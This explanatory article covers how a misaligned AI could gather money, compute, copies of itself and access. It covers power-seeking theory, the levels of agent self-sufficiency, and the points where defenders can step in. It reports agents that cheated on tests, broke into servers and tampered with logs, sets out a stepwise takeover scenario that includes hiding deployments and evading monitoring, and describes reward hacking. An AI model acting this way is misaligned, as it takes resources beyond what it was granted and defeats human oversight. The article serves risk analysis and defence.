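# How a misaligned AI could accumulate resources, and where defenders could stop it

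## What resources does an AI need, and where can defenders step in?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system accumulates resources when it gains control of more than people gave it for its task. These resources can be money, computing power, running copies of itself, wider permissions, or people working for it. Researchers who study the loss of human control over AI worry that a system whose goals differ from its makers' could use them to keep operating after people try to stop it, and to do harm that it could not do from a single machine.

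### Models, weights, compute and agents

A present-day AI system is built around a *model*, a program that learns from very large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, an enormous set of numbers that determine the strength of the connections inside it. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model, so companies guard their weights closely. Nobody can reliably recall a stolen copy. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model *open-weight*.

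*Compute* is the hardware AI runs on, mainly specialised chips, and time on that hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the first stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a finished model once takes far less compute, so anyone who obtains the weights avoids most of the expense.

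An *instance* is one running copy of a model. With enough compute, the same weights can run as thousands of instances at once, each doing a different job, and stopping one leaves the others running.

An *AI agent* is a model plus software that lets it act. Given an objective, it works out steps, uses tools such as a web browser or a payment account, checks the result and continues. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that browse the web, write and run code, and make decisions over long periods with little human intervention. An agent's software can run on a cheap machine and send each step of reasoning to a company that rents out access to a model, so the agent does not need its own copy of the model's weights. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, reports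 that customers can currently get this access under a pseudonym. It also finds that the most capable reasoning passes through a small number of cloud companies worldwide, which gives defenders a place to look for such agents.

An agent "pursues a goal" if its actions tend towards some result and it changes course when something blocks the way. The phrase describes behaviour and does not imply consciousness or malice. Bollinger and colleagues, who profile AI systems with a method that security analysts use for human adversaries, keep such language for convenience but warn that it may describe the underlying computation poorly.

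### Misalignment and misuse

A *misaligned* AI pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. This can happen without anyone meaning harm. Suppose a distributor of hospital supplies puts an AI agent in charge of buying stock. The developer wanted hospitals to have full shelves, and trained the agent by rewarding it whenever the records showed an order filled on time. But the agent learned to pursue a high figure in the records. Nobody notices the difference as long as a high figure also means full shelves.

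Bengio and colleagues describe goal misspecification, where the training target is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. They also describe goal misgeneralisation, where the system learns the wrong goal from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place.

In *misuse*, a person directs the AI towards harm. Suppose a manager at the distributor tells the agent to buy up a scarce drug so that the firm can resell it at three times the price. The agent does what its user intends, so the fault lies with the manager. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish misuse from misalignment by who bears primary responsibility, because this suggests where to intervene. Courts can deter or punish a manager, but they cannot deter a misaligned agent in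 the same sense, so the fix has to start with how the developer trained and tested it.

Real cases can mix human and AI causes. A person might deliberately build an AI to escape human control. Or a developer might launch a money-making agent and stop supervising it. Qu and colleagues warn that such an agent could drift into illegal trade because it pays better, even though nobody chose that. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) tried to assign each of 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks to a human or an AI cause. Of the risks they could code, 21% went into an "Other" category because the cause was unclear or lay in the interaction between people and AI.

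### The kinds of resource

A resource is whatever widens what a system can do. Lists differ a little between writers, but six kinds cover most of them.

**Money** is the most general resource because it buys most of the others. An agent can spend from an account that a person or company opened for it, or from a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone with the secret key can control without verifying their identity. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) treats gaining cryptocurrency as "virtually indistinguishable" from gaining resources in general because it is so easily exchanged for goods and services. That seems a little strong, since many sellers deal only with customers they can identify. But Qu and colleagues point to a growing number of services that sell model access and cloud computing for cryptocurrency, and those are the purchases an agent needs most.

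**Compute** is the one resource an AI cannot run without. More compute lets it run more instances or reason for longer about a hard problem, and a very large amount would let it train new models. Instances can also do paid work, which converts compute back into money.

**Instances** supply labour. Ten instances can work on ten tasks at once, and if they run on machines with different owners, no single owner can stop them all. Each instance needs compute for as long as it runs.

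**Access rights** cover what a system can reach and what it may do there. Bengio and colleagues separate *access*, such as an internet connection or a link to a cloud platform, from *permissions*, such as authority to run code, make payments or open accounts. One right often leads to another. For example, an agent allowed to open accounts can obtain services its operator never set up for it. Access is a less predictable way to get other resources than money is, but it can let a system reach things no one sells, such as the control software of a power grid.

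**Human helpers** can do what software cannot, such as signing a lease in person or moving a crate. They may help for pay or because they were persuaded to, and they need not know that an AI is behind the request. Qu and colleagues cite a platform, RentaHuman, through which AI agents can already hire people for physical tasks.

**Physical equipment** includes servers, laboratory machines, vehicles, robots and the power supply behind them. It lets an AI act directly on the physical world, but it is slow to obtain, hard to hide, and sells for less than it cost. An AI with money but no equipment has to act through people or machines that belong to someone else.

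More of any of these resources is not always better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could bring about a global catastrophe, states that if a system gains new options without giving anything up, and its old options keep their value, the best result it could achieve cannot get worse. That result may not improve, though, and the system may not use the new options well. When those conditions don't hold, a resource can be irrelevant or leave the system worse off. The distributor's purchasing agent, for example, might benefit greatly from a second warehouse but would have no use for a gene sequencer.

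### Why an AI without resources is fragile

The distributor's agent starts with nothing of its own. The company pays for its server and model access, and the agent spends the company's money. Qu and colleagues place such agents on the lowest of four levels of independence, where a human sponsor supplies the accounts, the compute and the means of payment. They call ending such an agent "trivial", since someone can stop the process or revoke its credentials.

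The next level up is the *self-funding agent*, whose expected income covers the cost of running it, including model use, outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It does not need a sponsor, but whoever controls the machine or account it runs on can still stop it, however much money it has. To survive being stopped, it would have to use the money to run instances elsewhere.

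An *unauthorised deployment* is a set of AI instances running without permission from whoever owns the model or the machines. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, uses the similar term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in what its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes as a pilot exercise. It concluded that agents in use inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment (*Progress Report*, 2026). Whether an unauthorised deployment lasts depends partly on the *takedown rate*, the share of its running instances that defenders shut down in a given time. The deployment shrinks if defenders remove instances faster than new ones start.

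Where a model runs therefore matters as much as what it is like. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo contrasts a misaligned AI on a lone server in the Bahamas with one that runs on an AI company's servers and is used by a vast number of people. The lone AI has to acquire almost all its resources, while the other starts with the compute, users and access that the company provided.

The off switch also works only on machines that people know about. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a role-playing exercise in Washington in which the players responded to a misaligned AI by unplugging servers around the world. The shutdown took them a few months, by which time a very capable AI was hiding on a handful of computers, and the players lost. A game like this is weak evidence, since its outcome depends on what the players assume the AI could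 do. The delay is more instructive, because an AI needs only a gap between the first sign of trouble and a complete shutdown to hide copies of itself.

### From a misaligned system to harm

A misaligned AI causes harm in three steps: people make the system, it gains resources, and it uses them harmfully. For the distributor's agent, the first step happened in training, before it had bought any gloves.

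The second step begins when a common drug becomes scarce. Orders run late and the agent's figure drops. The agent spends part of its purchasing budget on extra compute and starts more instances to watch suppliers' prices. The figure recovers, and a busy manager, pleased with it, raises the agent's payment limit. The agent then rents a second warehouse and hires temporary staff to run it. Soon some of its instances are running on rented machines that nobody at the company knows about. The agent needn't be hostile to do any of this, because resources help keep the figure high, as they would help with many other goals.

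In the third step, the agent buys the region's whole supply of the drug so that its own customers' orders are never late. Hospitals that buy from other suppliers run out. The company switches off the agent it knows about, but the instances on the rented machines keep placing orders.

*Defence at creation* acts on the first step by keeping people from building or releasing misaligned systems, and thieves from stealing models they could turn into such systems. In the invented case, the developer could have rewarded the agent for full shelves instead of tidy records. Or it could have tested the agent in a simulation where tidy records did not keep the shelves full, and held back the release when the agent chose the records. Most of this work falls to AI developers, with outside testers and regulators checking them.

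*Defence at accumulation* acts on the second step by stopping a misaligned system that already exists from gaining or keeping resources. A much wider group does this work, because each resource has someone who can withhold it or take it away.

| Resource | Who can refuse or withdraw it |
|---|---|
| Money | Banks and payment companies; for cryptocurrency, mainly the exchanges and sellers that accept it |
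| Compute | Cloud companies and owners of chips |
| Instances | Whoever runs the machines; companies that rent out access to models |
| Access rights | The administrators of each account or system |
| Human helpers | The helpers themselves, hiring platforms, the police |
| Physical equipment | Sellers, landlords, electricity suppliers, the police |

A fixed spending limit would have helped the distributor, as would a rule that only a named employee may rent servers. The cloud company could have asked who was behind the new accounts. Banks in many countries must already identify their customers, a duty usually called "know your customer". A government could place the same duty on companies that rent out compute.

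The two defences depend on different information. A developer trying to stop misalignment has to find out what a system's goals are, and these may not show in its behaviour until circumstances change. A bank or cloud company can act on an odd payment or a sudden order for servers without knowing whether a misaligned AI or an ordinary criminal is behind it. But it may have to act fast. Bollinger and colleagues note that human hacking campaigns unfold over weeks or months, while an AI agent could acquire resources in hours.

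An AI can only cause harm this way if every step happens, so making any one step less likely lowers the overall risk. Defenders can also protect potential victims directly. For example, a hospital with its own three-month supply of the drug would have come through the shortage. This protection has to match the particular harm, though, since a drug reserve does nothing against a cyberattack.

Some misaligned systems could do damage without acquiring more resources. Bollinger and colleagues describe an AI that an institution puts in charge of something important, such as military supplies, and that does damage with the access it already has. If a national health service had routed every hospital's orders through the purchasing agent from the start, the agent could have caused the same shortage without renting any servers.

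## Why would a misaligned AI seek resources?

The distributor's purchasing agent rented servers and a warehouse because they kept its figure high. Other misaligned systems might acquire resources for either of two reasons. An AI that plans ahead might work out that resources help with almost any goal. Or training might leave an AI with a habit of taking whatever helps it finish a task, without any long-term plan. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated the planning explanation since the 2000s, while experiments on what training teaches are more recent.

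### Instrumental convergence

An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps achieve something else. For most people, money is an instrumental goal. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems would share certain "drives" even if their designers gave them harmless goals, including drives to protect themselves, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently. In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the more general *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar instrumental goals.

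Applied to resources, the argument runs as follows:

1. A highly capable AI could have almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis*, because it treats intelligence and goals as separate dimensions that can vary freely.
2. For most final goals, and in most situations, more resources raise the chance of success.
3. A capable AI can work this out and will act on it.
4. So a capable AI will probably try to gain resources, whatever its final goal is.

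The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which goals are possible, so it doesn't imply that training is equally likely to produce every goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts the thesis for the sake of argument but calls it a fair concern that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have a randomly chosen goal.

The claim that resources help with most goals has a physical basis. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) points out that an agent could modify or dismantle almost anything in its environment for resources. But some goals don't reward gathering resources. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, and hoarding resources would only delay it.

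Critics object most to the step from "resources would be useful" to "the AI will pursue them". Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually care about several things. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The argument therefore works best for an agent that cares about only one thing, or that cares too little about what it would damage by acquiring resources.

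Thorstad also distinguishes the claim that an AI would pursue resources from the stronger claim that it would pursue them until humanity permanently loses control. Arguments for existential risk need the stronger claim. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), for example, bases a six-premise case for catastrophe on the idea that very intelligent agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have incentives to seek power over humans. Defenders have to worry sooner, because an AI with a modest goal and a few hidden servers is already hard to switch off.

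### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to formalise the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). They modelled an agent that moves between a fixed set of states. A *reward function* gives each state a score, and the agent takes the route that earns it the most. They asked which routes are best under most reward functions, rather than finding the best route for a single one.

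Suppose an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, someone shuts it down permanently. If it goes right, it can enter any one of three other states and stay there. The agent cares only about the long run, so only the score of its final state matters.

There are 24 ways to assign the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states. In 6 of them, the shutdown state gets the top score, and the agent should go left. In the other 18, one of the three states to the right gets it. So if each end state is equally likely to be the best, going right is correct three times in four. With 99 end states on the right, it would be correct 99 times in 100. The agent usually avoids shutdown in this example because shutdown is only one of several possible outcomes, not because the agent fears it.

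The general theorem covers any two groups of long-run outcomes where the larger group contains a copy of the smaller one, once the states have been relabelled. Turner and colleagues proved that if any reward function's scores are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the larger group as favour the smaller one, under some conditions on how the groups overlap. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthened the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. In one toy environment, the original theorem showed that avoiding shutdown is best under at least half of the shuffles, and they raised that to at least three-quarters. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately would be best under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

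Turner and colleagues also defined power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the score of the state, and *V*\* is the highest total the agent can earn from there. E is the average over possible reward functions. The *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step the agent has to wait. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the score of the state the agent is already in, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every score is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random score. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such scores.

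These results assume that the agent always chooses perfectly and knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues caution that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can observe only part of the situation. The most widely applicable version also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, and it gives every shuffle of the scores equal weight, although developers do not pick reward functions at random.

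The theorem is also about options, which are not the same as resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. Even in their framework, choosing more options can be a mistake. In one of their examples, one path leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3. Yet the path to greater power is best only one time in three, because for most reward functions it is a detour. For the purchasing agent, a second warehouse might be such a detour if its order is due tomorrow.

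### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he puts on those two outcomes would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but does little to increase the chance that he will commit one. Similarly, he argues, an AI that has some capacity to learn values and is trained in a reasonably well-chosen environment doesn't need luck to end up with acceptable goals.

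As evidence, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model's answer to a direct moral question may differ from what an agent does when an extra server would help it finish a job. But Thorstad is right that "three times in four" describes a list of possible goals, and researchers have to study training to find out which of those goals trained systems have.

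Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He uses a randomly chosen goal to express ignorance about what an AI wants, and notes that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power "would be more than enough to worry about". He does not claim that the goals of real AI agents will be close to random.

Thorstad also doubts that counting end states makes sense. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that were a good prediction, developers could make an AI safe by adding a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is not a good guide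 to whether it would accept shutdown. One reply is to count only outcomes that differ in ways likely to matter to the agent. This seems reasonable, but it requires some knowledge of the agent's goals, which the theorem was meant to do without.

Gallow tests the thesis by imagining Sia, a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds that in a one-off choice between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Across a wider range of decisions, he finds that she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards gaining resources.

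The bias towards later choices follows from the same arithmetic as the fork. Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. She will probably pass up the first prize, because it would have to beat every later prize to be worth taking. Gallow denies that this amounts to a drive for resources, or even for survival. The same bias can lead Sia to play Russian roulette if she gets a further choice each time she survives a round.

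Gallow's negative result depends on how he samples Sia's desires. He assumes that learning how much Sia likes one possible world reveals nothing about how much she likes any other. Most recognisable goals do not work like this. An agent that wants full shelves wants them in nearly every world, so money that helps to fill shelves is useful to it almost everywhere. Gallow has replied to objections that he chose the most natural distribution of desires he could think of, and has asked critics which one they would use instead. That is a fair challenge, but any better choice has to build in facts about the goals that AI systems actually have.

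Tarsney's version comes closer to how money works. He describes an agent's position by the set of odds it can bring about. If gaining an all-purpose resource keeps every old possibility open and lets the agent shift the odds a little further toward any outcome, then any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will want the resource and accept at least a small loss or risk to get it. Few real choices meet these conditions, because most acts close off some possibilities while opening others.

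Tarsney proves that when there are trade-offs, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets it give any one outcome a one-in-two chance and leaves the others at one in six each. An agent that is happy with all but one of the outcomes should pick A, which guarantees it a good outcome, while B gives it a five-in-six chance. An agent that wants just one of the four should pick B, which gives it a one-in-two chance instead of one in three.

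This problem is smaller if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. An agent with nearly any goal would have reason to seek such power, unless it already expects to do very well or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little about AI agents in a world like today's, where many powerful actors hold each other in check.

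More mathematics may not settle the dispute. Kovarik and colleagues list what a model would need in order to test the full argument from badly specified goals to human extinction. For example, it would have to let an agent take apart almost anything and get around restrictions in some realistic way, such as acting through other people or making copies of itself. To give a rigorous answer, it would also have to be simple enough for experts to find the best strategies. Toy models like the fork are simple enough but lack most of the other required features.

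### When the drive is weak

A misaligned AI has less reason to seek resources if getting them means giving something up, might fail, or takes too long to be worth the wait.

The first factor is the agent's *horizon*, or how far ahead it cares about results. If the discount factor γ is 0, only the next state counts, so the agent compares the shutdown state with the junction and ignores everything beyond the junction. If the scores are random, each is equally likely to be higher, so the agent prefers going right half the time instead of three times in four. The drive weakens gradually as the horizon shortens. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. If the purchasing agent cared only about today's orders, it would have no reason to rent a warehouse that opens next month.

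A low chance of success has a similar effect. Suppose that going right works only with probability *p*, and that failure leaves the agent with a score of 0. Going right is then worth *p* times the best score on that side. When the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, this beats the shutdown state for 3*p*/4 of reward functions, which is 75% when success is certain, 37.5% when *p* is 0.5, and 7.5% when *p* is 0.1. A more capable AI will succeed more often, which raises this share. This is one reason why an AI that leaves resources alone today might seek them after an upgrade, even if its goals stay the same.

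An AI with easily satisfied goals also has less to gain. If the highest possible score is 1, an agent that already expects 0.95 should gamble everything for the full score only if its chance of success is above 95%, while an agent that expects 0.05 should do so at anything above 5%. Training an AI to be risk-averse would raise the chance of success it needs before gambling. An easily satisfied agent can still want resources for protection. Tarsney notes that such an agent will particularly want the power to avoid its few worst outcomes. For example, a purchasing agent with full shelves might build up a reserve in case of shortages.

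### What training can teach

An AI can also learn to take resources without reasoning about the long run. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, a *grader* (a person, a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes behaviour that earns high scores more likely.

Suppose the purchasing agent sometimes ran out of computing time during training. In a few attempts, it found spare machines, finished the job and got a high score. Training then strengthens the steps that led to the score, including the search for machines. After enough repetitions, the agent may seek extra compute whenever a task runs long, even though its developer never meant to reward acquiring resources. The agent doesn't need a plan for using the machines after the task.

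A simple agent has learned to overvalue a resource during training. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also learned the goal of collecting keys, and when the researchers put it somewhere with plenty of them, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a language model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge would make such a crude mistake.

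A language model could learn to find out what the grader will score highly and do that, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. If the grader rewards finished tasks without checking how the model finished them, a reward-seeking model has a reason to take whatever resources help it finish, including machines it was not given.

An AI system can score well without doing its job, and this is easiest to see in simple systems. Thorstad recounts a case in which researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. He argues that language models are much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal, because they understand what people mean. But a model could know exactly what its developer wanted and still learn to do something else if training rewards that instead.

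*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) provides some evidence that agents will compete for resources even when their survival doesn't depend on them. The researchers ran small simulated worlds, each with six AI agents that spent energy every day and earned it by solving a limited number of tasks. The agents voted for a leader who decided who got the tasks. In the standard version, agents that ran out of energy dropped out, but in four of the worlds running out had no effect. Agents in those four worlds made only 1 transfer of energy to each other, compared with 41 in the matched standard worlds. But they still held 89 contested elections and promised access to tasks 36 times.

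Four worlds are a small sample, and the agents had little to do except compete for work. They could also still see their energy balances, so they may have been treating those balances as scores to raise. Even so, they kept competing for control of a scarce resource after the researchers removed the most obvious reason to want it.

Why an AI takes resources affects what it does with them when its task ends. An AI that cares only about its current grade has little reason to keep extra servers once it has been graded. An AI with a long-term goal has reason to keep them running and to hide them. An AI acting out of habit might also leave them running, because nothing in its training rewarded it for giving them back.

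## Where could the resources come from?

Whether an AI takes resources out of habit or as part of a plan, it has to get them from someone who already has them. It could earn or steal them in the outside economy, or divert its developer's machines. People could also hand it control of resources because it does useful work.

### Living off the outside economy

An AI that supports itself in the outside economy has to earn money, keep it where it can spend it, and exchange it for computing time. Qu and colleagues collect examples of agents that already earn money, including some that have completed remote freelance jobs in animation, game development and architectural design. One developer reported that an agent had written and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. According to the Chinese AI company MiniMax, its M2.5 model can run for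 about a dollar an hour in some set-ups, or about $168 a week. An income like the blogging agent's could therefore barely cover the cost of running one such agent. It would be hard to scale up, because ten agents writing the same sort of post would compete for the same readers.

Other agents trade shares or cryptocurrency. An agent needs money to start trading and can lose all of it, so trading suits an agent that already has a reserve.

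An AI also needs a way to get paid. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) points out that a bank will not open an account for an agent because it has no passport or company registration. Card payments don't suit it either, since processors charge a minimum of about 30 cents and one agent might owe another only a tenth of a cent for a single answer. A cryptocurrency wallet avoids both problems, because software can generate the wallet's keys by itself and some networks charge only a fraction of a cent per payment. New payment standards such as x402 and Google's AP2 could let a program authorise and complete a payment with no person involved.

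Agents could also use these systems to earn money from one another. In Xu's example, one agent hires another to run a computation. The hiring agent pays into a *smart contract*, a program on a shared public ledger that holds the money. The other agent does the job and submits a mathematical proof of it, which the program checks before releasing the payment. Neither agent has to identify itself to the other. This works well for jobs that a program can check, such as a calculation, but badly for a logo or a legal opinion, whose quality someone has to judge. Xu also proposes that agents could borrow against their reputation, since they have no property to offer as security. This would be very risky for the lender, because an agent that failed to repay could abandon its identity and generate a new one.

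Crime is another source of income. Qu and colleagues mention spam, phishing, other scams to gain money or access, and illegal trade carried out by hired helpers. They expect good alignment training to make an agent less likely to turn to crime, but do not think it can rule this out when crime keeps paying better than honest work. Crime is also riskier than honest work, because victims complain and banks and police already look for these offences, whoever commits them.

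An AI could take over other people's computers instead of getting money to rent servers. Home computers would be a poor substitute, because a leading model is too large to run on one of them and runs very slowly when split across many machines with ordinary internet connections.

### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues use the term *self-sovereign agent* for an AI system that can pay for, copy and adapt itself without human help. They describe four levels of independence that lead up to it.

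| Level | What the agent can do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out tasks with a sponsor's money, accounts and machines | The sponsor can stop it at any time |
| 2. Self-funding | Earns enough to cover its running costs | It depends on one machine or account, which the owner can close |
| 3. Replicating | Rents new machines and starts copies of itself on them | Defenders may remove copies faster than it can start them |
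| 4. Self-adapting | Changes its own methods, tools and code when conditions change | A change can break something that used to work |

To get from level 1 to level 2, an agent has to work reliably for long periods. Agents build on their own earlier output, so a small mistake early in a job can spoil everything after it. In a 2025 test, leading agents completed only about 2.5% of the freelance projects they were given, but that result is a year old and newer models may do better.

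To reach level 3, a self-funding agent has to open accounts with other cloud companies and pass its keys, instructions and memory to each new copy. Even then, the copies share weaknesses. If they all earn money on the same website in the same way, a single change to the site's rules could cut off income for all of them at once.

A level 4 agent could respond to such a change. It would notice the fall in income, try a new method in a test environment, adopt it if it worked and go back to the old one if it didn't. Qu and colleagues consider reliable self-modification unsolved, because agents that try to improve themselves often get worse at things they could already do. In April 2026, they acknowledged that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet.

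Whether a developer can cut off the copies' funds also depends on how their wallets are arranged. If all the copies share a wallet with their developer, the developer can cut them off by withdrawing the money. Alternatively, each copy could have its own wallet and pay part of its surplus to the developer. Each copy could also keep everything it earns, which would leave the developer with neither income nor control. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first.

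Qu and colleagues argue that central control by cloud companies and governments can make such agents rarer but cannot rule them out, since an agent can spread across several companies and countries. That seems right, but a handful of agents that earn just enough to rent a few servers would have far fewer resources than even a medium-sized company, though they would be a nuisance to find.

### Truth Terminal

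The best-known AI-run account to gather money is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) describes how it became a millionaire on paper. Andy Ayrey, an independent researcher, made the chatbot by training an open-weight model on his conversations with another AI. Its posts were strange and often obscene, and many promoted a mock religion based on an old internet joke. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen liked the posts enough to give the chatbot about $50,000 in Bitcoin.

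In October 2024 somebody created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, named after the joke religion. A user of X invited the bot to post its wallet address so that people could send it some. It did, and it ended up with about 1.93 million coins, which were worth a million dollars when the price reached $0.52. The price later peaked at $0.85, which valued all the GOAT in existence at almost $900 million. The bot held only about 0.2% of the coins, and Lazar thought it could probably have sold its share for a good part of the listed value.

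Ayrey did much of the work. He chose which posts the bot replied to and blocked its racist posts before they appeared. The bot could act only through him, so he also carried out its transactions. Many people tried to trick it into sending them money, but it couldn't send any without him.

It is unclear how much credit the AI deserves for the coin. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, connect the gift with the bot's ambition to launch a token, but they agree with Lazar that an anonymous person created GOAT. According to Lazar, Ayrey had hinted months earlier that he might do something similar. The bot contributed by writing posts that people enjoyed and shared.

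Truth Terminal had far more money than it needed to run, yet it remained at level 1 because it could do nothing without its keeper. It got rich without being good at any ordinary job, so tests of paid work may underestimate how much money an AI could attract. But this kind of income depends on being publicly known as an AI. The price of GOAT plunged when a spelling mistake led someone to conclude that the bot was really a human. A misaligned AI trying to stay hidden could hardly raise money this way.

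Qu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal as a partial version of a self-sovereign agent. They note that most similar projects also depend on a single source of income, usually novelty coins, and could lose it if one platform changed its policies.

### The developer's own machines

An AI that already runs on its developer's servers doesn't need to earn money, hold it or rent servers. It is also close to far more compute than it could easily buy. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and an AI diverts 1% of them for its own use. If chips rent for $2 an hour, an outsider would pay $336,000 a week for the same 1,000 chips. The blogging agent, earning $200 a week, would need about 32 years to cover one week's rent.

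In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the agents had found a way to cheat on their tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. Some later gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems.

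Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the attack, wrote in August 2026 that it felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", in a passage quoted by Platformer, a technology newsletter. Cotra had in mind a takeover that begins inside an AI company. It would go roughly as follows:

1. A group of agents sets up a hidden deployment on the company's machines and keeps it running. *Agents have done parts of this: they have worked together without permission and gained access that nobody gave them. A lasting hidden deployment is still conjecture.*
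2. The group interferes with the systems that should detect and remove it. *Agents in the July attack had some success in tampering with activity logs. Disabling a company's monitoring for any length of time is conjecture.*
3. It draws in newer and more capable models, and tries to give them goals that suit the group. *Conjecture.*
4. The newer models hide the deployment better and extend it. *Conjecture.*
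5. The company hands more and more of its work to AI agents, until the group controls the company's operations and the development of its future models. *Companies are already handing work to agents. That a hidden group could gain control this way is conjecture.*
6. Governments and armed forces come to depend on these models, and the group uses that dependence to seize power by force. *Conjecture.*

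Cotra expected leading agents to be able to sustain a hidden deployment within about six months, but was less definite about when the later steps might follow. The 50% figure is an impression of how serious the incident was, and no one can measure how close agents are to a takeover. Even if agents had completed half the steps, the rest could be much harder.

Experts also disagree about what the July attack shows about the agents' aims. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* calls it "a clear instance of unauthorized resource acquisition". Haggstrom's *Going rogue* quotes a more cautious expert, Buckley, who warns against calling the models rogue. Buckley says they had no agenda of their own, and people had deliberately relaxed some security controls and underestimated what the models would find. The two views are compatible, since a reward-seeking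 agent can take machines just to score well on its test.

That matters most for the third step, where the agents would have to care about what happens after their own tasks end. They would also have to give a new model the goals they wanted it to have. If AI companies cannot do this reliably with full control over training, a group of agents working in secret might not manage it either. But the agents might not need to shape the new model's goals very precisely. A model that had learned to cooperate with other agents and cover up for them could be enough.

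This source is vulnerable because a single company owns everything. Once its staff know about the deployment, they can cut off the machines, replace the stolen credentials and reinstall the software from clean copies. An outside group would have to find machines in several countries to do the same to a replicating agent. But the staff have to notice the deployment first, and the AI may be able to alter the records they rely on. Stopping every agent as a precaution would also interrupt the company's own work, so managers might hesitate if the evidence was unclear.

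### Resources handed over willingly

The last two steps of Cotra's sequence depend on people giving AI systems more control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could end in catastrophe even if no AI plots against anyone. The paper defines *gradual disempowerment* as a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces people in each.

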